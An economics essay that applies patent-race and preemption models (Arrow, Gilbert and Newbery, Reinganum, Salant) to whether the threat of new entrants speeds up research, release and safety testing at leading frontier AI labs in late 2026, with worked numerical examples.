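# Does the threat of entry push a leading AI lab to race on capabilities?

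## The question, and what counts as a leader, a threat and a race

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the most prominent are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A common view is that the leading lab dares not slow down because a competitor would overtake it. If so, the strength of a lab's potential competitors affects how fast AI capabilities grow, and perhaps how carefully labs check a new model before releasing it. Economists have argued for decades over the more general question of whether a dominant firm innovates faster when it fears new competition.

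Two answers are plausible. The first is that the threat of entry pushes a leader to innovate. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, observes that the mere threat of a disruptive newcomer can rouse a sluggish incumbent. A firm that would lose its customers by standing still has a reason to innovate that a safe firm lacks. The second is that the leader prefers to leave things as they are, because a new product would partly replace the profits it already earns and it would gain only the difference (economists call this the replacement effect). Shapiro adds that established firms often resist innovations that threaten them, sometimes by shutting rivals out illegally. A threatened leader can also cut prices or buy the newcomer, and either may cost less than winning a research contest.

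The dispute goes back at least to Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 credited large firms with much of modern progress, and Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from inventing than a competitive firm. Gilbert (2006) surveyed later research in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and found no prediction that holds across all markets. Individual models do give clear predictions, and Gilbert thinks the task is to work out which model fits which market.

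### Leaders, challengers and newcomers

A leader is the developer with the most capable models, or the largest share of the profits, at a given time. A challenger is a firm that could match or overtake the leader, whether or not it already sells a competing model. A secure leader is one that no challenger could displace. Secure leaders are rare in practice, but the idea is a necessary baseline, because a threat makes a lab hurry only if the lab moves faster than it would with a secure lead.

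The threat of entry is the prospect that a firm not yet competing at the frontier will start competing there if the leader leaves it room. This is narrower than competition in general, as three invented cases show.

Suppose first that one lab is years ahead and nobody else has the money or staff to follow. This lab is secure. It may still work fast because better models bring in more revenue or because its researchers want to see what happens, but not because it fears being displaced.

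If the lab instead faces a funded newcomer that is a year behind and has nothing to sell yet, it loses no customers today. But it might lose many next year, and it can act on that prospect before the newcomer enters the market. This is a pure threat of entry. FutureSearch describes one such newcomer, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, DeepMind's former head of reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, when it had released no model, paper or product. FutureSearch also sees a high risk that labs of this kind will sell themselves early or never reach broad capabilities.

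Finally, suppose three labs are level with each other and all have products on the market. Each loses business next month if it falls behind this month. A fourth firm with money but no product may add very little to this rivalry.

The economic question about entry is how a lone lab's behavior changes when a newcomer appears behind it. Most observable evidence in AI, however, comes from labs that are already level with each other.

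Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the labs dislike the word "race" in public, but thinks it plainly fits. Siegler lists what they might be racing for: human-level general AI, AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. But two labs are racing only if one lab's effort depends on what it expects of the other. If each is going as fast as its chips and staff allow, and would do the same if the other vanished, they are not racing.

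### Three kinds of speed

"Faster" can mean at least three things. Research pace is how quickly a lab develops more capable models, whether or not anyone outside sees them. The release date is the day customers get a model. The testing period runs from when a model is ready to evaluate until its release, and the lab uses this time to look for dangerous behaviour or misuse.

A hypothetical lab has a model ready to evaluate on 1 March and tests it for eight weeks. The table shows how other changes affect its release date.

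| What the lab does | Ready to evaluate | Testing period | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its usual schedule | 1 March | 8 weeks | 26 April |
| Speeds up research | 1 February | 8 weeks | 29 March |
| Halves its testing | 1 March | 4 weeks | 29 March |
| Speeds up research and tests longer | 1 February | 12 weeks | 26 April |
| Speeds up research, then holds the model back | 1 February | 8 weeks, then a wait | 1 June |

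A lab can release a model earlier by speeding up its research or by halving its testing. Only the second takes a risk with safety, but an outsider who sees only the announcement can't tell which the lab did. A lab can also train a model quickly and release it late, for example because it lacks the chips to serve customers or thinks the model is too dangerous to sell.

OpenAI shows a similar gap between research and release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading labs, reads the scores off a chart that OpenAI published in November. The chart measures how well each model predicts text, with lower scores being better. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, scores about 0.76, and an unreleased internal model scores about 0.73. Public rules can widen the gap. When Siegler described the frontier in August 2026 as more or less paused, the White House was planning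 to vet frontier models before wide release. Such vetting changes release dates but need not stop a lab from training its next model, so a month with few launches is weak evidence that research has slowed.

The claim that competition makes labs race therefore breaks up into three questions:

1. Is a threatened leader faster than the same firm would be if it were secure?
2. Is a threatened leader faster than its challenger?
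3. Does a threatened leader test less?

People easily confuse these questions. Evidence that newcomers invest more than an established firm shows how leader and challenger compare, but not whether the established firm sped up when the newcomers appeared. A leader might also respond to a threat by hiring and buying chips without changing its testing period.

### The frontier in late 2026

At the end of November 2026 no lab was clearly in front. Parekh puts the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, level at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, with GPT-5 set at 150. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on the group's own work tasks. Overall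 scores also hide differences between skills. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The same two models tied on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on the GDPx benchmark but call it bad at software engineering. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Anthropic ahead on third-quarter revenue, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, and on business customers' spending on model access, with 55% of the total (a figure from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor). ChatGPT still leads among consumers, and Google owns its own chips, cloud and distribution. Parekh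 and Pejic, writing eight days apart, both call the industry a two-horse race, but Parekh means Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic means Anthropic and Google.

The lead also changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks each. A lab can keep the lead when one of its models overtakes another. When OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, for example, the company stayed on top, where it remained for at least 194 days in a row. Using Epoch's data, Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another, so each lab held it for three or four months on average. Some of those changes probably mean little, because the scores are imprecise. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the leading GPT-5.5 Pro, when the error range on each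 score was more than ten points wide.

Other firms follow close behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI has recorded no frontier model from outside the United States in that time. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, reports that the number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers hold that position for only a few months. The brief also warns that first-mover advantages and control of chips and cloud services could yet entrench a few firms. For now, no lab resembles the textbook monopolist. Gilbert points out that Arrow's monopolist faces no competition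 in either the product it sells or the one that might replace it. Every frontier lab faces competition in both. The word "profits" is also a poor fit, since OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter. Pejic puts OpenAI's at 24 times Anthropic's, accounting differences aside.

This makes it harder to apply a theory built around one incumbent. The same company can be both leader and challenger. Anthropic leads in sales to businesses but is still catching up in consumer chat, so a model of incumbency might give different predictions for its coding tools and its chatbot. There is also no secure leader to use as a comparison. The closest example is GPT-4's year in front, which is a single case from early in the industry's history. Newcomers are also only one source of pressure. If OpenAI brought a release forward this month, competition from Anthropic and Google would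 be a more likely reason than a start-up with no product. Haste among frontier labs is therefore poor evidence about the effect of entry in particular.

Shapiro's notion of contestability probably applies best to AI. It concerns how far profitable sales shift towards whichever firm offers customers more. In principle, that can be measured whether there is one incumbent or three, and whether the better offer comes from a start-up or from Google. Where customers are attached to a brand or find switching expensive, few sales will shift, so the incentive to innovate is weak.

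### Two tools: a difference in profits, and a success rate

Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. People tend to forget the second profit, which matters as much as the first.

Suppose a lab earns 10 units a year from its present model and would earn 14 with a better one, before research costs. If the lab is secure, the better model is worth 4 a year to it. Now suppose a challenger would take most of the lab's customers if the lab kept its present model, leaving it with 3. The better model would still bring in 14, so it is now worth 11. The threat has raised the incentive to improve entirely by lowering the profit from not improving. But if challengers could also copy the better model within weeks, so that the lab earned 5 with it and 3 without, it would be worth only 2, less than it was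 to the secure lab. So a threat can raise or lower the incentive to improve, depending on whether it reduces the lab's profit more with the present model or with the better one.

A firm's incentive is how much a discovery is worth to it. To model when the discovery will come, economists use a hazard rate, which Gilbert thinks is better called a success rate in this setting. It is the chance per unit of time that a firm's research succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. In the simplest version the rate is a constant, *h*, which the firm can raise by spending more, and the chance of success by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). At a rate of 0.5 a year, a lab has a 39% chance of succeeding within a year and waits two years on average. At a rate of 1, the chance is 63% and the average wait is one year. With a constant rate, a lab that has spent three years on a problem without success is no closer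 to solving it than one that has just started. That assumption may suit some kinds of research but clearly does not suit others.

Whether a threat speeds up the leader is a separate question from whether the leader is faster than its challenger. Suppose a secure leader works at a success rate of 0.5 a year. A challenger appears, working at 1, and the leader responds by raising its own rate to 0.8. The threat has cut the leader's average wait from two years to fifteen months, but the leader is still slower than the challenger, which succeeds first about 56% of the time. Now suppose the leader works at 0.8 whatever anyone else does, and the challenger works at 0.3. The threat hasn't changed the leader's speed, and the leader is much faster than the challenger. Neither example covers testing, because a success rate describes the wait until the research works, and the testing period begins after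 that.

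## What a secure leader and a threatened leader gain from being first

Arrow's claim that a monopolist has less to gain from inventing seems to conflict with a 1982 argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery that a monopolist would pay more for an invention than any outsider could afford. The results differ because Arrow assumes that a monopolist that fails to invent keeps earning what it did before, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that it loses its market to whoever invents instead.

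### One invention, three values

In a simple example, customers buy more as the price falls, following P = 100 − Q. They buy 20 units a year at a price of 80, and 40 at a price of 60. One firm, the leader, supplies the whole market at a cost of 60 per unit. At its most profitable price, 80, it earns 20 on each of 20 units, or 400 a year. A new method then becomes possible that cuts the unit cost to 40, and whoever develops it gets permanent, exclusive use of it. If two firms have different costs, the one with the lower cost takes the whole market by charging slightly less than the other's cost. Research costs are left out until the next step.

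If the leader is secure, nobody else can develop the method. With the method, the leader would cut its price to 70, sell 30 units and earn 900 a year. It already earns 400 a year, so the method would add 500.

An outside inventor starts with no profit. It too would like to charge 70, but the leader could then undercut it using the old method, so the outsider has to charge just below 60. At that price it sells 40 units with a margin of 20 and earns 800. The invention is therefore worth 800 to the outsider and only 500 to the leader, even though the outsider's total profit with it is lower. This is Arrow's result, and it comes from the replacement effect, a term Shapiro credits to the economist Jean Tirole.

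Now suppose that the outsider will get the method if the leader doesn't. The leader still earns 900 a year if it wins, but if it loses, the challenger undercuts it and it earns nothing. Winning is therefore worth 900 a year to the leader, 100 more than it is worth to the challenger. If the method goes to whichever firm spends most on research, the leader can always spend a little more than the challenger can afford. This is Gilbert and Newbery's result. The extra 100 arises because competition reduces total profit. A single owner of both methods earns 900, while two competing owners earn 800 between them. Gilbert calls this difference the efficiency effect, another of Tirole's terms.

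The threat has raised the leader's incentive from 500 to 900. The leader's incentive is now also larger than the challenger's, by a margin that depends on the size of the advance. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the new unit cost.

| New unit cost | Gain to a secure leader | Gain to a challenger | Gain to a threatened leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 625 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 900 |
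| 30 | 825 | 1,200 | 1,225 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The threat adds 400 to the leader's gain in every row, because the leader would lose 400 if it did not advance. This nearly triples the incentive for a small advance and increases it by about a quarter for the largest one.

The leader's edge over the challenger shrinks down the table and then disappears. With a unit cost of 10, a monopolist would charge 55, which is below the leader's old cost of 60, so the old method no longer limits the price. Arrow called such an advance drastic. In this market, any advance that brings the unit cost below 20 is drastic. A challenger with a drastic advance becomes a monopolist and earns everything the leader could have earned, so the two firms value the advance equally and the efficiency effect gives the leader no reason to outspend the challenger. Vickers's doctoral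 thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), credits von Ungern-Sternberg with the corollary that an incumbent is especially keen to win minor innovations.

### The general condition

Three profits decide the contest. Call the leader's profit as sole owner of the old and new technologies *M*, its profit if the challenger wins *L*, and the challenger's profit in that case *C*. Winning is worth *M* − *L* to the leader and *C* to the challenger. The leader outbids when *M* − *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

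*M* > *L* + *C*.

A sole owner must be able to earn more than the two firms would earn between them in competition. This is usually true, because a sole owner could run both businesses exactly as the competitors would have, and then earn more by not undercutting itself. The condition also holds under gentler competition than the example assumes, such as when each firm chooses how much to produce instead of undercutting the other's price (Cournot competition). With unit costs of 60 and 40, the leader would then keep 44 a year after losing, and the challenger would earn 711. The invention would be worth 856 to the leader, still more than to the challenger. The condition can fail if the leader would run the new business badly, since *M* is then smaller than a competent owner could make it.

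The threat of entry strengthens the leader's incentive to be first whenever *L* is less than the leader's present profit. This is easily the case if the challenger would take most of the leader's customers. If the challenger would instead serve people who never bought from the leader, its arrival adds nothing to that incentive, however impressive its technology.

### New products

Arrow's result concerns a cheaper way to make the same product. A new AI model is often also a new product, and Gilbert gives two reasons why the result does not directly apply to new products. Firms that compete with distinct products usually earn some profit from them, so a competitor may also have profits that a new product would replace. A monopolist can also sell the new product alongside the old one and charge each group of customers more than it could with a single product.

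A small example shows how this can reverse the ranking. There are 100 customers, and production costs nothing. Half of them would pay 10 for the old product and 8 for the new one, and the other half would pay 8 for the old and 10 for the new. A secure monopolist with only the old product charges 8, sells to everyone and earns 800. With both products it charges 10 for each and earns 1,000, a gain of 200. If competing firms instead sell the old product at its cost of zero and an outsider invents the new one, the customers who prefer the new product will pay only 2 for it, because they can have the old one for nothing. The outsider earns 100, half of the monopolist's gain.

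Gilbert reports that Greenstein and Ramey showed in 1998 that a monopolist can gain more than a new competitor even when every customer prefers the new product, provided that what customers will pay varies in the right way. Arrow's ranking is more likely to hold when firms compete hard to sell the old product and the new one makes it obsolete, because the old product is then not worth selling alongside the new one. An AI lab that keeps selling a cheap older model beside an expensive new one somewhat resembles Greenstein and Ramey's monopolist, so the replacement effect should hold it back less than the first example suggests.

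### How the threat sets the date

When a firm should finish an invention depends both on how much it values the invention and on how much more it costs to finish sooner. Suppose in this example that the interest rate is 10% and that development costs 20,000e^(−0.3*T*) if the firm finishes in year *T*, with the whole sum due on completion. Finishing at once would cost 20,000, finishing after three years about 8,100, and finishing after nine years about 1,300.

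At 10% interest, a challenger's 800 a year for ever is worth 8,000 on the day it starts. The challenger breaks even when development costs exactly that much:

20,000e^(−0.3*T*) = 8,000, so *T* = ln(2.5)/0.3, or about 3.1 years.

If the leader planned to finish in year five, a challenger could finish in year four and make money. The same is true if the leader plans any date after 3.1 years. A challenger that finished before then would lose money even if it won, so the leader has to finish just before 3.1 years. It could afford to finish as early as 2.7 years, because the prize is worth 9,000 to it, but it has no reason to spend the extra money.

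A secure leader has no rival to beat. Each year it waits, development gets cheaper, but the extra 500 a year starts later. It picks the year *T* that maximizes e^(−0.1*T*) × (5,000 − 20,000e^(−0.3*T*)), which is ln(16)/0.3, or about 9.2. Development then costs 1,250.

The threat therefore brings the invention forward by about six years and lowers the leader's value today from about 5,500 to about 1,800, counting its profits from the old method. The threatened leader still does better by preempting, because it would be worth about 1,050 if it let the challenger win. The size of the prize explains some of the hurry, but most of it comes from the danger of finishing second, since a challenger with no rival would wait until about year 7.7.

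How much the leader hurries also depends on the challengers' development costs. If development cost challengers twice as much as it cost the leader, they would break even at year 5.4, and the leader could wait until then. If it cost them more than 6.4 times as much, they would not break even until after year 9.2, when the leader would have finished anyway, so their presence would not affect the leader's date.

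All of this assumes that a challenger would notice a slow leader and respond. Gilbert and Newbery modelled the contest as an auction in which only the winner pays its bid, but in research the loser has spent its money too. Vickers shows that when losers also pay, the outcome depends on who commits first. If the leader must announce its spending first, it has to spend as much as the prize is worth to the challenger, or the challenger will beat it. But if the challenger must commit first, it stays out, because it knows the leader would top any sensible amount. The leader then wins with almost no spending and has no reason to hurry.

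The third possibility is that the firms commit at the same time without seeing each other's plans. No pair of fixed plans is then stable, so the firms must randomize. Gilbert and Newbery themselves constructed a case of this kind, with no luck in the research, in which the challenger wins more often than the leader. Vickers finds all three orders of play unsatisfactory and prefers models in which firms keep adjusting their effort during the race. The order of play is a serious gap in the simple theory, because the leader's six-year speed-up depends on a challenger that can wait, watch and still act in time.

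### Inventions that stay on the shelf

The leader can choose not to use an advance it wins, though this section has so far assumed that it does. Once it has sole rights to an advance, no challenger can use that advance against it, so it is again a secure leader. Whether it releases the advance then depends on the secure leader's gain of 500 a year, even though it did the research for fear of losing 900.

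Suppose that bringing the finished invention to market would cost either firm another 6,000. A challenger would do it, since its sales would be worth 8,000, but the leader would not, because the extra 500 a year it would earn is worth only 5,000. The leader would still outspend the challenger for the invention, because keeping it away from the challenger protects the 400 a year from the old method. That income is worth 4,000, while the challenger would pay at most 2,000 for the right to develop the invention. The leader then shelves the invention, which a secure leader would never have researched. Customers go on paying 80, whereas the challenger would have charged them a little under 60.

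Economists call such inventions "sleeping patents". A leader may even pursue ones that are no better than what it already has. If a challenger had a second method with the same unit cost of 60, and the firms competed by choosing quantities, each would earn 178 a year, whereas the leader alone earns 400. The leader would therefore pay up to 222 a year to keep the method off the market, and the challenger would pay up to 178 to use it. If the second method were worse, with a unit cost of 65, the leader would pay up to 175 and the challenger up to 100. The less useful the technology is, the more the leader would pay relative to the challenger.

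A threat of entry can speed up research without bringing the release forward, and can even delay release compared with a world in which the challenger had won. The effect on release depends on what keeps challengers out. A patent excludes them whether or not its owner uses the invention. But if the barrier is that customers tend to stay with the first product they adopt, the leader has to release its product to keep challengers out. Vickers points to a parallel in research on brands, where preemption does lead to an earlier release. As demand grows, a market eventually has room for one more brand, and the established firm launches it shortly before a newcomer could do so at a profit.

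### Where the argument breaks down

More than twenty years after the 1982 result, Gilbert listed several assumptions that it needs. The firm that spends the most must be almost certain to win. The patent must give complete protection, and there must be no other way into the market. The monopolist must face no competition in the old technology, and the winner must be unable to bargain with the loser over the invention.

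Certainty about who wins is a strong assumption, because it lets a small difference in incentives decide the race. In the example, the leader values the method only an eighth more than the challenger does, and it wins every time. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, describes the 1982 model as one in which an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leading firm behave like a monopolist and still preempt its rivals. If research involves luck, an advantage of that size only shifts the odds. The leader then also keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so the replacement effect returns.

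The result is just as sensitive to the number of routes to entry. Vickers considers *N* separate inventions, any one of which would let a challenger compete on equal terms. To keep the challenger out, the leader must win them all by bidding the full value of entry on each, which is profitable only if *M* − *L* exceeds *N* × *C*. If the two firms would earn equal profits after entry, this condition holds only if each earns less than 1/(*N* + 1) of the monopoly profit, which is a third with two routes and an eleventh with ten. In the version of the example where firms choose quantities, each would earn 44% of the monopoly profit, so a second route is enough to make the leader give up.

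Blocking many routes makes sense only if entry would set off a price war. The challenger would then expect to earn almost nothing, so it would bid almost nothing and the leader could block each route cheaply. In Vickers's model, the leader wins every patent only when competition after entry would be fierce enough. Gilbert and Newbery also looked at a market where new routes keep opening up, so the leader has to defend itself again in every period.

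The case for preemption is weaker still when several firms already share the market. Suppose two established firms with unit costs of 60 compete by choosing quantities and earn 178 each a year. If a newcomer entered with an equally good method, all three would earn 100. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 100 a year to get in, while each established firm would pay only 78 to keep it out. Together the established firms would lose 156, so they could outbid the newcomer, but each would prefer the other to pay, since both benefit if either one blocks entry. Adding a second incumbent thus reverses the outcome of the original model. Vickers shows that established firms can overcome this problem by bidding through a joint venture, and that they have an incentive to do so unless the patent reduces costs greatly.

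Firms already in the market may also value an advance differently, and the leader does not always value it most. According to Gilbert, Jan Boone found that when competition is aggressive, the most efficient firm values a new production method more than its rivals do, but when competition is weak, the least efficient firm does.

The leader in the example knows exactly when a challenger would break even, and finishes just before. Hsu and Lambrecht drop that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*. Their incumbent does not know what the investment would cost its challenger, while the challenger knows everything about the incumbent. They find that even a small probability of being preempted gives the incumbent an incentive to invest at the point where winning and losing are worth the same to it, which is inefficiently early. In the example, that point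 is 2.7 years instead of 3.1. A leader may therefore hurry more when it cannot judge how close its challengers are.

A leader may also doubt that any challenger would develop the method, which makes winning worth less to it. If it puts the chance at *q*, winning is worth 500 + 400*q*, because with probability 1 − *q* it would have kept its old profit anyway. At a 50% chance, winning is worth 700, which is more than the secure leader's 500 but less than the challenger's 800. The leader values the method more than the challenger does only if it puts the chance above 75%. The economist Jennifer Reinganum, whom Vickers quotes, also observed that an incumbent may not know that a potential entrant exists until the entrant has already invested.

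### If the firms can sell the invention

Gilbert and Newbery's model assumes that the losing firm makes no deal with the winner afterwards. But if a challenger wins, the two firms together earn 800 a year when a single owner could earn 900, so both could gain if one sold its technology to the other. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that the possibility of such a sale removes the leader's advantage.

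Suppose the firms know that, if the challenger wins, the leader will buy the invention for 850 a year. The leader would then earn 900, pay 850 and keep 50. If the leader won the research contest, it would keep the full 900, so it will spend at most 850 a year to win, which is also what winning is worth to the challenger. The two amounts would be equal at any other price too. The leader therefore no longer has a reason to outspend the challenger, and the firm with lower research costs wins. Salant concluded that if firms can transfer patents and the entrant is the more efficient researcher, preemptive patenting never occurs. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but it could be either of them.

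The chance of selling the invention to the leader affects who makes it far more than when it arrives. If that chance raises the prize from 800 to 850, several equally efficient challengers competing for it break even at 2.9 years instead of 3.1, so the invention arrives slightly earlier. But if the leader is less efficient than the challengers, it may stop its own research and wait to buy the invention. The advance would then arrive years earlier than under a secure leader, even though the leader did less research than before. Someone who looked only at the industry's pace would wrongly conclude that the threat had made the leader faster.

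The leader's efficiency matters because, without trade, a leader can win even if it is the worse researcher. In the example, it can bear development costs up to an eighth higher than the challenger's. If its costs are 10% higher, it spends 8,800 to finish at 3.1 years, while the challenger could do the same work for 8,000. The leader still gains because the prize is worth 9,000 to it. Salant's objection concerns this wasteful kind of preemption, but it fails if a sale is too difficult or expensive to arrange. Competition law may be the biggest obstacle, because a regulator may forbid a sale that leaves one firm in control. As Vickers explains Salant's argument, such a ban can backfire because the monopoly survives anyway and the less efficient firm does the research.

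Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1984 that Salant had allowed trade in only one market. Firms that can sell a finished patent can also sell research inputs. The leader could acquire the challenger's superior methods at the start or buy the whole company, whichever is easier, and then preempt everyone else at the challenger's lower cost. On this view, the leader still preempts if selling the patent would cost more than the leader's inefficiency does, or if research inputs are easier to trade than patents.

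Vickers sides with Gilbert and Newbery in "the vast majority of cases", for two main reasons. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and Europe would be very unlikely to allow an exclusive license that created a monopoly, and an incumbent's experience usually makes it at least as good at the research as a newcomer. Both are judgments about typical industries in 1985, and Vickers supplies no data for either. Vickers also gives a counterexample to the second, which is that an oil company may well have no advantage in developing nuclear energy. A leader experienced in one technology may be a poor researcher in the technology that replaces it.

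Gilbert and Newbery's reply has limits too. Some of what makes a firm good at research, such as years of experience, may be impossible to sell separately from the firm. The competition law that blocks the sale of the patent is likely to block the sale of the firm as well. Vickers points out that buying a rival works only when there is just one, because a leader with many rivals would still have to race the others.

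## What changes when research success is uncertain

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm that spends the most is certain to win. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, assumed instead that spending only improves a firm's chances. Under that assumption, when the advance is drastic, the leader invests less than its challenger and will probably lose to it. The leader still invests more than it would if its position were secure.

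### The race, step by step

A leader and a challenger start research at the same time. Each chooses a success rate, *h*, without seeing the other's choice, and pays for it every year until one of them succeeds. Each increase in the rate costs more than the last. The first to succeed gets the whole market permanently, and the other gets nothing. Until then, the leader keeps earning its existing profit, which is the only difference between the two firms.

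Call the value of winning *V*, the old profit *π* a year, the yearly cost of research *c*(*h*), the interest rate *r* and the other firm's success rate *k*. While the race is still on, a firm's position in it is worth

*W* = (*hV* + *π* − *c*(*h*)) / (*r* + *h* + *k*).

The numerator is the firm's expected gain per year. The denominator is the interest rate plus the chance per year that somebody ends the race. For the challenger, *π* is zero.

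Suppose a firm considers raising its success rate slightly. It would pay more each year and have a slightly better chance of receiving *V*. But success also ends the race, so the firm would give up *W* when it won. It therefore raises its rate until the marginal cost equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race:

*c*′(*h*) = *V* − *W*.

The prize is the same for both firms, so the one with the higher *W* chooses the lower rate. Vickers proves by contradiction that this is the leader. Suppose the leader's rate were at least as high as the challenger's. Its *W* would then be no higher than the challenger's. But the leader could copy the challenger's rate, face a rival no faster than the one the challenger faces, and collect the old profit as well, so its *W* would have to be higher. The leader's rate must therefore be lower. The argument extends to several identical challengers,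 so with *n* firms in the race, the leader's chance of finishing first is less than 1/*n*.

This is Arrow's replacement effect again. A leader that slightly reduces its research effort is less likely to win but can expect to collect its existing profit for longer, while the challenger has no existing profit to prolong.

### Faster, but still behind

The drastic advance in the earlier example cuts the unit cost to 10. The leader earns 400 a year from the old method, and whoever wins will earn 2,025 a year, which is worth 20,250 at 10% interest. Suppose a success rate of *h* costs 25,000*h*² a year (an invented figure), so the marginal cost is 50,000*h*.

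For a secure leader, *k* is zero, so the rule reduces to *h*² + 0.2*h* − 0.065 = 0 and the leader chooses a rate of about 0.174. Being in the race is worth about 11,560 to the leader, and the remaining 8,690 of the prize equals the leader's marginal cost.

Now suppose a challenger with the same research costs appears. Each firm's best rate depends on the other's, and the only pair of rates that are best responses to each other is about 0.283 for the leader and 0.293 for the challenger. The threat raises the leader's rate by more than 60%. Working alone at this new rate, the leader would wait 3.5 years on average for a success instead of 5.8. The challenger still finishes first 51% of the time.

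The leader speeds up because the value of still being in the race falls from 11,560 to about 6,110, now that the race can end in defeat. The prize is unchanged, so the leader has less to lose by ending the race and spends more to raise its success rate. The challenger goes slightly faster still because its position is worth only about 5,600.

A larger profit from the old method widens the gap between the firms but also makes the leader respond more strongly to the threat. If the leader earned 1,600 a year from the old method and nothing else changed, it would choose a rate of only 0.064 when secure and 0.245 when facing a challenger with a rate of 0.286. The threat would nearly quadruple the leader's rate, but the challenger would still win 54% of the time.

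So Reinganum disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery about who wins. But in both models a threat speeds up the leader, at least for an advance like this one, as it did in the earlier example without luck.

The secure leader spends about 760 a year on research and the threatened leader about 2,000. But the threatened leader can expect to spend less in total, about 3,470 compared with 4,350, because the race with a challenger lasts only 1.7 years on average. Vickers credits Reinganum with the general point that a firm facing more rivals may spend faster and still spend less overall.

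### When the firm pays up front

The leader's response depends on when it pays for research. Reinganum's model follows Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1980) in assuming that firms pay as they go and stop paying once anyone succeeds. Lee and Wilde found that a firm always spends more on research per year when its rivals work faster. They were revising Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), which assumes that each firm pays the whole cost at the start and cannot recover it. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

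A faster rival reduces the chance that a firm's own research will earn a return. A firm that pays for research as it goes can stop spending when the rival succeeds, but one that paid everything at the start can't recover the money. In Loury's model, more rivalry can still raise the spending of a firm with no current profit, but only if the firm's success rate is higher than its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate. A leader's current profit loosens this condition slightly, by 0.04 in the example.

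Suppose a success rate of *h* costs 60,000*h*², paid once at the start, and everything else stays the same. A secure leader then chooses nearly the same rate as before. The table shows how the leader responds as equally efficient challengers join.

| Number of challengers | Leader's rate, paying as it goes | Leader's rate, paying at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.194 |
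| 2 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.166 |

When the leader pays as it goes, each additional challenger makes it work faster, but by less than the one before, and its rate never passes 0.405. When the leader pays at the start, one challenger speeds it up a little, but adding a third makes it slower than a secure leader. A single challenger could also slow it this way if the challenger's research were much cheaper than the leader's. Customers would still not wait longer, because more firms are trying. With three challengers, one of the four firms succeeds after about 1.5 years on average, compared with 5.7 years for a secure leader alone.

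Vickers found it hard to choose between the two models and sketched one that combines them. In it, a firm buys its laboratories and equipment at the start, then pays its researchers until someone succeeds. Even in a simplified version, more rivals could raise or lower both kinds of spending. AI labs also have both kinds of cost. A lab can stop renting chips when a project ends, but it cannot get back what it spent on a data centre. It may be able to use the data centre for something else, though, so not all of that money is sunk in Loury's sense.

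### Smaller advances

If the advance is not drastic, the efficiency effect applies again and makes the leader's prize larger than the challenger's. The larger prize encourages the leader to invest more, but the profit it already earns still encourages it to invest less. Reinganum proved that the leader invests less than the challenger if the advance falls only a little short of drastic. For smaller advances, either firm may invest more.

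The next table compares the drastic advance with a small one that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50. After the small advance, the winner would earn 625 a year if it were the leader and 400 if it were the challenger. Both firms pay for research as they go. Research labeled "cheap" costs a tenth as much as in the earlier example.

| Advance | Research | Secure leader | Threatened leader | Challenger |
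|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Costly | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Small | Cheap | 0.216 | 0.739 | 0.592 |
| Drastic | Costly | 0.174 | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Drastic | Cheap | 0.712 | 2.717 | 2.729 |

The threat hastens the leader in every row, but the leader outpaces the challenger only when the advance is small and research is cheap. When research is slow, the leader can expect to collect its old profit for many years, so it is reluctant to end the race. When research is quick, somebody will soon end that profit anyway, so the leader cares about who does it. For the small advance, the leader starts to outpace the challenger when both firms work at a rate of about 0.078, or one success in 13 years. For an advance that cuts the unit cost to 40, this happens at a rate of 0.3, or one success in just over three years. For a drastic advance, the leader never outpaces the challenger.

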